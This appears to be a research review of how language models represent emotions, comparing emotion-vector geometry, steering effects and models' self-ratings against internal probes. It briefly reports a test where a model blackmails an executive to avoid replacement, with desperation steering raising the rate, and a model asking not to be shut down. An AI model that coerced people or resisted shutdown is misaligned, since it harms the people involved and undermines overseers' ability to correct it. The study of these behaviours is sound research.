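Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, using the same 100 topics for every emotion. In each story, a character felt the emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get the vector for "sad", for instance, they averaged the activations over all the sad stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions.

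Some vectors also responded to features of a text that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran neutral dialogues through the model and found the directions along which its activations varied most. They removed enough of these directions from every emotion vector to account for half of that variation. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

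The vectors for fear and anxiety had high cosine similarity, as did those for joy and excitement and those for sadness and grief. The cosine similarity between joy and sadness was negative. A clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into ten groups. One included joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration.

These cosines depend on which emotion words are on the list. Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all the emotions have in common, so a negative cosine between joy and sadness means only that they differ from the average emotion in opposite ways. A list with more pleasant emotions would have a different average and therefore different cosines.

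The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for about 27% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for about 14% and ran from serene or reflective emotions to angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on the first component correlated at 0.81 with ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how activated or calm it is).

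The first component would account for all the variation if the emotions differed only in valence, and for less than 1% if they differed equally in every possible dimension. About 59% of the variation lies outside the first two components. A report based only on valence and arousal might therefore confuse fear with anger, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal, but a readout that used the other dimensions could still distinguish them.

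### Replications in open models

Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variation and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72, and the second accounted for 13.4% and correlated with arousal ratings at 0.67. With only 45 rated emotions, the difference between the valence correlation of 0.72 and Claude's 0.81 could easily be chance.

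Near-synonyms had almost the same vectors. The cosine was 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared", and 0.977 between "joyful" and "happy". A readout that removed the overlap between "afraid" and "scared" would have about 39 times the noise variance of a plain projection. That matters little for specificity, since few people would distinguish the two either. Broader families of emotions were easier to tell apart. On average, 95% of the ten nearest neighbours of an emotion in the anger family were also in that family. The figure was about 89% for fear, but only 58% for warm emotions such as compassion. About a third of the 171 emotions changed family when the clustering algorithm started from a different random point.

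The cosines also predicted how closely the vectors' scores varied together on text that Claude had not written. Hollowell correlated the scores of every pair of vectors from token to token in the passages that activated them most, and these correlations closely matched the cosines (r = 0.907). The main exceptions were near-synonyms for unpleasant, low-arousal emotions, whose scores were less correlated than their cosines suggested.

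Distinctions within a family nearly disappeared at the strongest activations. Hollowell listed the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of 16 fear-related vectors. The 320 entries included only 72 different passages, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20. Hollowell compares the group to a single detector of racing hearts.

Part of the geometry comes from the words in the stories. A language model starts from an embedding table, which gives each token the same list of numbers whatever the context. Hollowell built emotion vectors from this table alone, without running the model. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.960, and the first component correlated with human valence at 0.48. Two emotions may therefore have similar vectors partly because Claude used similar words to write about them. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18, so the model's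 layers must add most of the information about arousal.

However, the emotion vectors respond to more than single words. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude messages from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The messages differed only in the dose. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for a life-threatening 8,000 mg than for a safe 1,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference.

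Other replications suggest that the valence axis is robust and the arousal axis is not. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each write a set of stories. The correlation between the first component and human valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Because these are the best values from dozens of layers, they look somewhat stronger than results from a layer chosen in advance. The correlation with arousal reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma when Gemma wrote the stories, but only 0.17 and 0.21 when Apertus wrote them.

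Which component captures arousal also depends on the list of emotions. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found a V-shaped layout in two more models, with neutral emotions at the point, pleasant ones along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. The layout's match with human ratings of valence and arousal was significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

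### Model size, depth and instruction tuning

Larger models might represent emotions more distinctly. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared three sizes of Gemma 2, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each size had a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which Google had trained further to follow instructions. The effective number of dimensions in the table would be 1 if one component accounted for all the variation, and 10 if ten components shared it equally.

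| Gemma 2 model | Share of first component | Effective number of dimensions | Correlation with human valence | Correlation with human arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 6.9 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 7.3 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 8.4 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 6.9 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 7.6 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 8.3 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

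Valence accounted for less of the variation in larger models, contrary to Hollowell's prediction, but emotions were no easier to separate. A simple classifier that assigned each new story to the emotion with the nearest average was about equally accurate at every size. Hollowell notes that Zhang and Zhong found better separation in larger Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, using trained probes for six emotions and a neutral class. The Gemma comparison does not isolate size, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and the 27B model from scratch.

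The rise in the arousal correlation with model size is also uncertain. In the 2B base model, the correlation was 0.50 at the layer Hollowell chose and 0.66 at the next layer. Using the next layer would remove nearly all of the difference between the 2B and 27B base models.

Separation does not grow steadily with depth. In the 27B base model, the first component's share peaked at 43% in layer 10, fell to about 27% around two-thirds of the way through the network, and rose again to about 42% in the last of the 46 layers. Near-synonyms overlapped more at the two-thirds layer than in the embedding table. Van der Ben and colleagues found opposite patterns for valence in two models. In Apertus, the first component had almost no relation to valence until halfway through the network, while in Gemma-4-E4B the relation was strongest before the midpoint and then largely disappeared. The overall arrangement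 of emotions in Gemma stayed similar across layers, so valence had probably moved to other components. A probe trained on one layer may therefore fail at another even if the model still represents the same distinction.

Instruction tuning changed little, and at the main layer no change exceeded the thresholds Hollowell had set in advance. "Regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were among the emotions that shifted most at every model size. All these results seem to depend considerably on the choice of stories. Word counts alone, without any language model, matched an emotion's stories on one half of the topics to its stories on the other half for about 88% of emotions.

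### Cross-effects of steering

Overlap matters more if changing one emotion in a model also changes its judgements about others. This happened in LLaMA 3.1 8B, where steering the model towards sadness raised its ratings of anger in short stories. Bigelow and colleagues used their map of those ratings to arrange six emotions in a hierarchy, which first separated happiness and surprise from sadness, anger, fear and disgust. A map of the model's activations gave the same hierarchy.

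Steering towards one emotion tended to raise ratings of others in its group, while the average effect on the other group was close to zero. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in this average, and happiness did fall when the researchers steered towards sadness. The hierarchy is therefore better at predicting which emotions will rise together than which will stay the same.

Bigelow and colleagues repeated the experiment with six story genres and with six arbitrary concepts, including animals and magic. Distance on the map predicted cross-effects less well for genres than for emotions (a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.65) and did not predict them for the arbitrary concepts. But steering towards an arbitrary concept changed the ratings of the other five concepts more than steering towards an emotion or genre did, and changed the concept's own rating less. Related representations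 are therefore not the only source of cross-effects. Another may be a tendency shared by all the ratings.

Steering with differences between averages also had smaller side effects than steering with probe weights, but its largest effect on the intended concept was smaller too. A fair comparison of their specificity would adjust the steering strengths until both methods had the same intended effect. Steering with probe weights at a single layer did not change the ratings because later layers cancelled it, so the researchers had to steer across seven layers. Similar cancellation may be the cause if steering at one layer has no effect on a neighbouring emotion.

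Vectors for many different emotions can also affect the same judgement of whether something is good or bad, even though that judgement is not about any particular emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude pairs of activities from a set of 64, such as formatting data or helping someone to defraud elderly people, and asked it to choose one from each pair. They used the choices to calculate a preference score for each activity. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more strongly a vector correlated with preferences before steering, positively or negatively, the more steering with it tended to move scores in that direction (r = 0.85).

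### A broad axis from good to bad

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a similar axis without starting from emotions. They trained several language models to navigate a maze made of neutral symbols, rewarding them for reaching some symbols and punishing them for reaching others. They then built one vector from the rewarded paths and another from the punished paths.

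The reward and punishment vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, even when the researchers compared each kind of path only with neutral ones. Comparing rewarded and punished paths directly with each other would have made the vectors opposite by construction. The punishment vector aligned with negative emotions and promoted words about failure and impossibility. Steering with it made the models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and repeatedly abandon their own lines of reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

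Han and colleagues interpret the axis as functional welfare, an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the model relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything. Steering had the same effects in models that had never seen the maze, so they conclude that the axis existed before the maze training. According to Hollowell, the axis aligns closely with the valence axis of emotion vectors built with Sofroniew and colleagues' method (R² = 0.948).

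This is good evidence that one broad dimension can influence what models say about themselves. That dimension could affect reports of sadness, fear and boredom alike, making them harder to tell apart. Researchers could test this by steering a model along the dimension and asking about each emotion separately.

The axis may also become more consistent in larger models. *AI Wellbeing* reports that several independent measures of functional wellbeing agree more closely as models grow. This is compatible with the falling share of valence in Gemma 2, because a model can represent good and bad more reliably while representing more of the other differences between emotions.

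### Whose emotion a probe measures

An emotion vector can be active without representing the model's own state. In the Tylenol example, the "terrified" vector responded to the danger of the situation, even though the user said they felt great. It was active on tokens that the model had not written.

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote passages in which two people felt different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in later layers, while the other vector's activation stayed low. The vectors thus track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text.

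In conversations, the emotion a model represents depends on whose turn it is. The researchers gave Claude eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's, such as one from a user planning to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. The vectors' scores at the end of the message had almost no correlation with their scores just before the reply (0.11). The scores just before the reply predicted the emotion in the reply much better (0.87) than the scores at the end of the message did (0.59). The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight cases, so a probe there may partly detect a general readiness to respond with care.

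The researchers then generated dialogues, varying the human's and the assistant's emotions independently. They built separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vector for the assistant's sadness during its own turn was very similar to the one for the human's sadness during the human's turn, but both were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the sadness of whoever was not speaking. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same result. The model therefore represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but does not seem to have separate emotion directions for itself.

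The original emotion vectors, which were built from stories, mostly resemble the vectors for the current speaker's emotions. If a user asks the model to write a widow's diary, a sadness probe will probably score high throughout, but researchers could not tell from the score whether the model's behaviour would change once the diary is finished. When the model rates its own sadness, the rating could also follow the user's sadness. The model would then be mixing up two people rather than two emotions, and researchers could test for this by comparing the rating with probes for both speakers.

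Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that tracked a character's emotion continuously, even when it was not relevant. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it or talked about something else. Out of 15 emotions, the classifier identified the right one 76% of the time when the character hid it and 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with 7% by chance. But the passages from ordinary documents that activated the classifier most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

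The model may instead use attention to recover a character's emotion from earlier tokens when needed. If so, asking the model how it feels would make it reconstruct an answer from the conversation, and a probe at a neutral moment just before the question could miss the information the answer will use.

### Emotion concepts or emotional states

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object that the vectors represent the meanings of emotion words and are not emotional states. They give two main reasons. First, human brain activity during fear varies between individuals and occasions, so a consistent fear vector looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. Second, human emotions reorganise how people process information. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and lasts for a whole episode. They argue that Claude's vectors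 only change what the model produces, as any other feature of the context would.

The first reason is a weak argument against emotional states, but it does mean that the vectors alone are poor evidence for uniform ones. Averaging over 1,200 stories gives a single vector for fear however much the individual stories vary, so the vector does not show that the model represents fear the same way each time.

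The second reason depends partly on a claim that neither paper tested. Goldenberg and Gross point out that the structure of the computation is fixed, and conclude that attention does not narrow. But how strongly a model attends to each earlier token depends on its activations, so an emotion vector could change what the model attends to. Researchers could test this by steering a model with the fear vector and checking whether its attention shifts towards descriptions of threats. Their argument is stronger on duration, since Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state.

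The vectors can still measure an internal state, because steering with them changes what the model does. Goldenberg and Gross themselves cite a test in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to zero. A test of specificity does not have to determine whether such a state is an emotion.

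The distinction between a concept and a state still matters for choosing a probe. In Claude's early layers, the vector for an emotion responds similarly to text about someone who feels it and text about someone who says they do not. Only later layers distinguish the two. Asking a model how sad it is could therefore raise the reading of an early-layer sadness probe because the question contains the word "sad".

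## Comparing models' ratings with probes during conversation

Asking a language model to rate anything can change an emotion probe's reading. In *Don't Ask*, a rating question about length shifted the models' happiness probe readings about as much as a question about how happy they were. *Don't Ask* is the second version of *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026), which reported in March that a small model's ratings followed its internal states, in some cases closely. For the second version, Martorell and Bianchi tested more models, read the probes after the question as well as before it, and compared each rating with all four probes. They concluded instead that the ratings reveal little about the model's state before the question and are not specific to the state the question names.

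### Design of the second version

The eight models were three sizes of LLaMA (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), four sizes of Gemma (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion) and one Qwen model (7 billion). Each took part in 100 conversations of ten turns. Forty were on everyday topics, and another 40 were on topics meant to push the model towards one end of a scale, such as boredom. Each model rated each state once per turn, which gave 1,000 ratings per state and model.

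The reading before the question is the probe's average score over the model's previous response. The reading after the question is the probe's score at the single token where the model starts its answer. For comparison, Martorell and Bianchi also read the probes at the token where the model starts replying to the user's next message instead of a rating question.

The probes worked fairly well in conversation. The researchers added an instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible", removed it once the model had responded, and measured the probe's score on the response. In all 32 combinations of model and state, these responses scored higher than responses written to sound like the opposite, and in 31 the difference was significant. The researchers also compared each probe's score at the token that opens a response with all four probes' average scores over the rest of the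 response. In 23 of the 32 combinations, the probe's opening score was more strongly related to its own average than to any other probe's. This comparison is a simple test of discriminant validity and a useful standard for the ratings.

Between the first and tenth turns, the average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose by 0.70, 0.86 and 0.46 points, while their probe scores before the question fell by 0.63, 0.51 and 0.33 standard deviations. Only impulsivity rose on both measures. The researchers therefore adjusted for the turn, so their main results show whether a rating is high for its turn when the probe score is also high for that turn. This adjustment makes the ratings agree better with the probes. Without it, 11 of the 32 associations between a rating and its own probe before the question were significantly negative, and only seven were significantly positive.

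### How the question changes the reading

The table gives averages over the eight models. An association of 0.33 means the rating rises by 0.33 standard deviations for each one-standard-deviation increase in the probe score. Each shift is the difference between the probe score after a question and the score at the next ordinary turn, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary-turn score.

| State | Association before the question | Association after the question | Shift after a question about the state | Shift after a question about length |
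|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.81 | −2.85 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.27 | −5.23 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.10 | −1.44 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.96 | 2.74 |

Across the 32 combinations, the median size of the shift after a question about the state was 3.1 standard deviations. On average, the questions moved the readings towards sadness, boredom, distraction and impulsiveness, although the focus probe rose in the three larger Gemma models. The researchers tried six kinds of question, including one about the formality of the conversation and one about the user's feelings, and the median shift for each was between 2.8 and 3.1 standard deviations.

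Subtracting a constant would not correct for this, because the rating question also removed much of the variation that usually carries over from one response to the next. A conversation with a relatively high happiness score at the start of one ordinary response, for example, tends to have a relatively high score at the start of the next. Averaged over the models, the correlations between successive responses were 0.41 to 0.58 for the four states. The correlations between the score after a rating question and the score at the next ordinary turn were only 0.00 to 0.17.

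A shift of five standard deviations towards boredom after a question about length is hard to interpret as a change of mood. Reporting an emotion can change people's bodily responses too, but a language model may be reacting mainly to the format of the answer. The probes came from prose answers, so a model about to write a single digit is an unusual case for them. Researchers could check this by asking for a digit that is not a rating, such as the answer to a sum, or by letting the model describe its state in prose before rating it.

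The ratings follow the probes more closely after the shift, whatever it represents. Over all 32 combinations, a state's own probe explained 8.4% of the variance in its ratings within conversations when read after the question, and 1.0% when read before it. A reading at the token that opened the previous response was nearly as uninformative as the average over that response, so the difference is not due to reading one token instead of a whole response. The closer match also depended on which rating question was asked. Happiness ratings had an association of 0.33 with the happiness probe after the happiness question, but only 0.07 with the same probe after the length question at the same turn.

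The probe applied after the question may partly detect the answer the model is about to give, so steering is more informative than these correlations. Martorell and Bianchi replayed 40 conversations to LLaMA 3B with the text unchanged and steered the model along each probe at different points. The table gives the change in rating, in points, between steering away from the state and steering towards it. They tested the random directions on 20 of the conversations.

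| State | Steered throughout | Only before the question | From the question onwards | Largest effect of 20 random directions, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 | 0.70 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 | 1.27 |

Steering before the question hardly changed the ratings, except for focus. When the researchers steered only the previous response, no rating changed by more than 0.05 points, although the probe scores on that response moved by 9 to 16 times their usual standard deviation. Too little variation in the states therefore does not fully explain the weak associations before the question. The model could have used its earlier activations through attention, but it apparently did not use them to rate most states.

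One possible reason is that the question asks how the model feels now, and the previous response is already finished. The researchers therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing that response. This raised the association with the earlier state by 0.03 to 0.05 for interest, focus and impulsivity, and made no reliable difference for happiness. The association was still no higher than 0.11 for any state.

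### Whether each rating follows its own probe

If ratings were specific, the happiness rating would follow the happiness probe more closely than the other three probes. Martorell and Bianchi tested this with probe readings taken after the question, when ratings were most likely to match their own probes. Ignoring sign, a rating's association with its own probe was the strongest of the four in nine of the 32 combinations, second in six, third in seven and last in ten. The median association was 0.11 with a rating's own probe and 0.13, ignoring sign, with the others. LLaMA 3B's focus rating, which followed the happiness probe instead of its own, also followed the interest probe (0.43).

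Random guessing would put the right probe first in eight of the 32 cases, so nine is no evidence of specificity. Because ranks ignore the size of the differences, the researchers also took each rating's association with its own probe and subtracted its strongest association with any other probe. For LLaMA 3B's focus rating, this gives −0.64 (0.03 for its own probe minus 0.67 for the happiness probe). The average over all 32 combinations was −0.08.

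The average can be negative even if the ratings do no worse than chance, because each rating's own probe is compared with the best of three others. To estimate what chance would produce, the researchers randomly shuffled the four probes among the four questions within each model, so that the focus rating's "own" probe might be the one for happiness, and recalculated the average. Over 20,000 shuffles, the mean was −0.15, and only 1.3% of the shuffles did as well as the real assignment.

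The ratings are therefore slightly more specific to their own probes than expected by chance, by 0.07 standard deviations. Most of this advantage comes from happiness, with a difference of +0.07 compared with −0.20 in the control. For focus and impulsivity, the differences were −0.19 and −0.20, somewhat worse than their controls. None of the four differences was significant on its own. The opening token of a response was most strongly related to the matching probe's average in 23 of 32 combinations, so the models' activations distinguish these states much better than their ratings do. However, the researchers ran that check on ordinary responses, and the probes may be less distinct after a rating question.

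The correlations between states also differed between methods, which is what Campbell and Fiske looked for in their table of traits and methods. Ratings of two different states had an average correlation of 0.23, while probe readings had an average correlation of −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. The table gives the correlation for each pair of states, averaged over the models.

| Pair | Ratings | Probes before the question | Probes after the question |
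|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and interest | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Happiness and focus | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Interest and focus | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Happiness and impulsivity | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Interest and impulsivity | 0.11 | −0.53 | −0.17 |
| Focus and impulsivity | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

The ratings blur some pairs of states more than others. Ratings of happiness and interest were less correlated than the probes for those states had been before the question, so accurate reports would have shown at least as much overlap. The clearest blurring was between focus and the other two positive states, because focus was almost unrelated to either of them before the question. The models also did not report being less interested when they were more impulsive, although the probes for interest and impulsivity had a strong negative correlation. These results are averages, and the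 models differ. The ratings of happiness and focus were more correlated than the probes before the question in seven of the eight models, but more correlated than the probes after it in only four.

### Whether overlapping directions explain the blurring

If overlap between directions caused the blurring, a rating of one state should follow another state's probe more closely when the two states' probes are more similar. Martorell and Bianchi found only a weak relation. The cosine between the probes explained 3% of the variance in the associations between ratings and other states' probes, which was not significant. The correlation between the probes' scores after the question explained 11%, which was significant.

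A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If a rating depended on the internal states only through its own probe score, its association with another probe should equal its association with its own probe multiplied by the correlation between the two probe scores. The median sizes of these two quantities were 0.11 and 0.15 respectively, which would give about 0.02, but the median association with other probes was 0.13. For LLaMA 3B's focus rating, the association with the happiness probe should have been no more than 0.03, but it was 0.67.

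Plain projections onto the probes' directions don't explain the results either, because each rating would then follow its own probe best. The ratings seem more likely to reflect a tendency that several answers share, or guesses based on the conversation. For example, a model might give high numbers for happiness, interest and focus whenever the conversation seems to be going well. The researchers also asked about length and formality, so they could test for a shared tendency by correlating those answers with the emotion ratings.

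The test of overlap covers only six pairs of concepts, and the ranking of the pairs was similar across models, with happiness and interest always the closest. The cosines also come from one part of the network, so they would miss interference in later layers. The 3% is good evidence against the simple account that similar probes produce similar ratings, but weaker evidence against entanglement in general.

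### Steering compared with random directions

Steering along a state's own probe moved the rating significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. The rating moved in the opposite direction for focus in Gemma 4B and impulsivity in Gemma 1B. Averaged over the models, the rating changed by 2.1 points for happiness and about one point for each of the other states.

Any disturbance to a model's activations might change its ratings, so Martorell and Bianchi compared the probes with random directions of the same length in two models. In LLaMA 3B, the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity had larger effects than all 20 random directions, but seven random directions had a larger effect than the happiness probe. LLaMA 1B was more easily disturbed. Steering along its happiness probe changed the rating by 5.17 points, more than any random direction did. However, random directions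 changed its focus rating by up to 3.96 points, while the focus probe changed it by −0.03. For interest, focus and impulsivity, between 11 and 20 of the 20 random directions had larger effects than the probe.

Without this comparison, the 1.28-point effect of the impulsivity probe in LLaMA 1B would have looked like evidence that the model's rating depends on its impulsivity. But even if a probe has a larger effect than every random direction, that doesn't show the effect is specific to the probe's concept, because random directions rarely resemble another emotion.

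### Ratings of the model and ratings of the user

The models also rated the user and, in the third person, the assistant. The assistant is the model itself, so ratings of the assistant should agree closely with the model's self-reports. The agreement was only moderate, with associations of 0.39 for happiness, 0.44 for interest, and 0.31 for both focus and impulsivity. Changing how the question referred to the model therefore changed much of what the ratings measured.

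The self-reports followed the ratings of the user almost as closely as those of the assistant, with associations of 0.27 for happiness, 0.37 for interest, 0.38 for focus and 0.27 for impulsivity. For focus, they followed the user's rating more closely than the assistant's. Some agreement is reasonable, since an interesting conversation may engage both parties. But if a model's self-report is mostly a judgement of the conversation, it will tend to resemble what the model says about anyone in it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, so a model whose reports don't separate itself from the user need not lack that distinction internally.

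### Model size

Larger models' ratings were more varied but no more specific. With each doubling in parameter count, the average correlation between ratings of different states fell by 0.18 in the LLaMA models and by 0.07 in the Gemma models. The advantage of a rating's own probe over the strongest other probe did not increase with size. It fell by 0.02 per doubling in LLaMA (not significant) and by 0.03 in Gemma (significant).

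These averages combine opposite changes. The interest rating became much more specific in larger LLaMA models. Its own probe was 0.32 behind the strongest other probe in the 1B model and 0.09 behind in the 3B model, but 0.84 ahead in the 8B model. The other three ratings became less specific. In Gemma, the happiness rating's own probe went from 0.22 ahead in the 1B model to 0.32 behind in the 27B model.

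As models grew, self-reports became easier to distinguish from ratings of the user, and the question caused a smaller shift. The association with the state before the question stayed close to zero. Martorell and Bianchi tested only three sizes of LLaMA and four of Gemma, all small by current standards, so these trends are a poor guide to frontier models.

### What changed from the first version

In the first version, Martorell mainly studied LLaMA 3B in 40 conversations about everyday topics such as meal planning and job negotiation, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Both versions used the expected digit as the model's rating and compared it with the probe's score on the previous response, but their results for the same model were very different. The first column below gives rank correlations over all turns and conversations, and the other two give associations adjusted for the turn.

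| State rated by LLaMA 3B | First version, before the question | Second version, before the question | Second version, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The contrast is even larger for LLaMA 8B. In the first version, its interest rating correlated at 0.96 with the interest probe before the question. In the second, the association was 0.11 before the question and 0.88 after it.

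The adjustment for turn explains only part of the difference. In the first version, the ratings and probe scores for interest and focus both rose during the conversations, which would produce a correlation even if the model had no access to its state. But within the first turn alone, where there is no drift, the correlations in the first version were still 0.52 for happiness, 0.55 for interest, 0.26 for focus and 0.65 for impulsivity. In the second version, correlations within turns averaged only about 0.1 over all models and states.

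The probes may be a larger part of the explanation. The first version used the difference between average activations, and the second also divided each coordinate by its variance. In LLaMA 3B, the first set of probes gave scores for interest and focus that rose over a conversation, while the second set gave scores that fell. The conversations also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probes. Still, the two probes for "interest" may have measured different things. Scoring the same conversations with both sets would show how much of the change in the results comes from the probes.

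The first version also excluded two combinations of model and state because steering along the probe moved the rating the wrong way. This is a reasonable check on a probe, but it favours agreement because it keeps only combinations in which the rating and probe are already known to move together. Martorell found that average agreement in the remaining combinations rose with model size. The second version kept all 32 combinations, and in it Martorell found no such increase before the question.

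In the first version, Martorell interpreted the steering experiments as suggesting that the model had some privileged access to its states, because its ratings changed even though the conversation did not. He narrows this conclusion in the second version. In LLaMA 3B, most of the effect comes from steering during the question and the answer. This is evidence that the ratings depend on activations at that point, but not that the model can report its earlier state.

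The first version also contained a cross-steering experiment, in which Martorell steered LLaMA 3B along each of the four probes and measured how well the ratings of the other three states followed their own probes. The happiness probe explained 30% of the variance in happiness ratings under the strongest steering towards distraction, and 76% under the strongest steering towards focus. Of the 12 cross-concept combinations, this was the only one that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Steering towards impulsiveness seemed to make the interest ratings follow their probe more closely, but that result was borderline.

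Steering adds the same vector in every conversation, so it cannot create a correlation just by raising all the scores equally. But steering also made both measures more variable. Entropy, which measures how widely values are spread, rose from 1.09 to 1.67 bits for the happiness scores and from 0.88 to 1.69 bits for the ratings. A correlation usually gets stronger when the quantities vary more, even if each rating is no more precise, so the model may have had more variation to report without getting better at reporting it.

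Steering along focus moved the average happiness rating, but it also moved the happiness probe, so the change in the rating may have been correct. The experiment therefore did not test whether reports of happiness and focus are separate. Martorell and Bianchi did not keep it in the later version, where they steered only along the rated state's own probe and along random directions. The claim that steering one state can improve reports of another is therefore based on the first version's probes and on one model.

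### Ratings and probes in deployed Claude models

The largest models that researchers have studied in this way are Anthropic's. The company publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each major model. The April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used both interviews and emotion probes. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards, directly compares interviews with probes.

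Anthropic had another Claude model interview Mythos 5 about its circumstances, with about 40 interviews for each of 41 starting questions. The questions covered subjects such as consciousness and whether Mythos 5 values being able to end conversations. When a question concerned something potentially negative, the interviewer asked Mythos 5 to rate its overall sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). Its average rating was 4.51, slightly above neutral.

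The researchers then read 57 emotion probes, built the same way as the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues, at the token where Mythos 5 started the answer containing its rating. The strongest correlations with the rating were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size, positive for pleasant emotions such as "refreshed" (0.40) and negative for unpleasant ones such as "exasperated" (−0.37). In the interviews where the rating and probes disagreed most, Anthropic found no clear pattern and no sign that the model was suppressing a state.

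These correlations are close to the 0.33 that Martorell and Bianchi found for happiness at the comparable position, after the question. They may also have a similar weakness, because the interviews covered many topics, and a question about being shut down could lead to both a lower rating and more negative probe scores without the model consulting its state. Comparing interviews that started from the same question would remove much of this effect. The model was also rating its situation, which a person can dislike while feeling calm. Finally, the strongest of 57 correlations would usually be somewhat weaker in new interviews.

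The comparison uses a single rating of valence, from negative to positive, so it cannot show whether Mythos 5 can report fear without also reporting sadness or anger. The other probe results in the June card are also mostly about valence. Anthropic grouped related probes into clusters. On average, the interview questions produced lower scores than messages from distressed users on the clusters for sadness, fear, anger and urgency, and higher scores on those for joy and tranquillity.

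The probe scores for individual sentences come closest to showing something more specific than valence. Among the 5% of sentences with the highest sadness scores, statements about not remembering past conversations were 8.5 times as common as in the responses overall. Sentences with the highest joy scores mostly expressed pleasure in the question. But sadness and joy also differ in valence. A more informative test would be whether the sentences that score highest for fear and for anger are about different things.

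### Leading questions and changes of wording

The interviewer's bias also affected the ratings. Anthropic ran some interviews in which the interviewer led Mythos 5 towards positive answers and others in which it led the model towards negative ones, and the average ratings differed by 0.85 points. This difference is almost as large as the one between Mythos 5 and several generations of older models, which averaged 3.5 to 3.6 and rated their circumstances about 0.9 to 1.0 points lower than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 rated its circumstances only 0.13 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

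The positions Mythos 5 took were more stable than this suggests. A language model rated their consistency across repeated interviews at an average of 7.55 out of 10, where 8 meant essentially the same position. But the ratings fell when Anthropic asked the questions at the end of three conversations in which Mythos 5 had drifted far from its usual character, for example by asking not to be shut down. The researchers picked these conversations as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such changes happen.

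The prompt's wording can also affect probe readings. According to Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos*, readings for joy and tranquillity rose and those for sadness and fear fell when the prompt said that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. A rating and a probe can therefore agree because both respond to a friendly introduction, in which case their agreement is poor evidence about the model's state in ordinary use.

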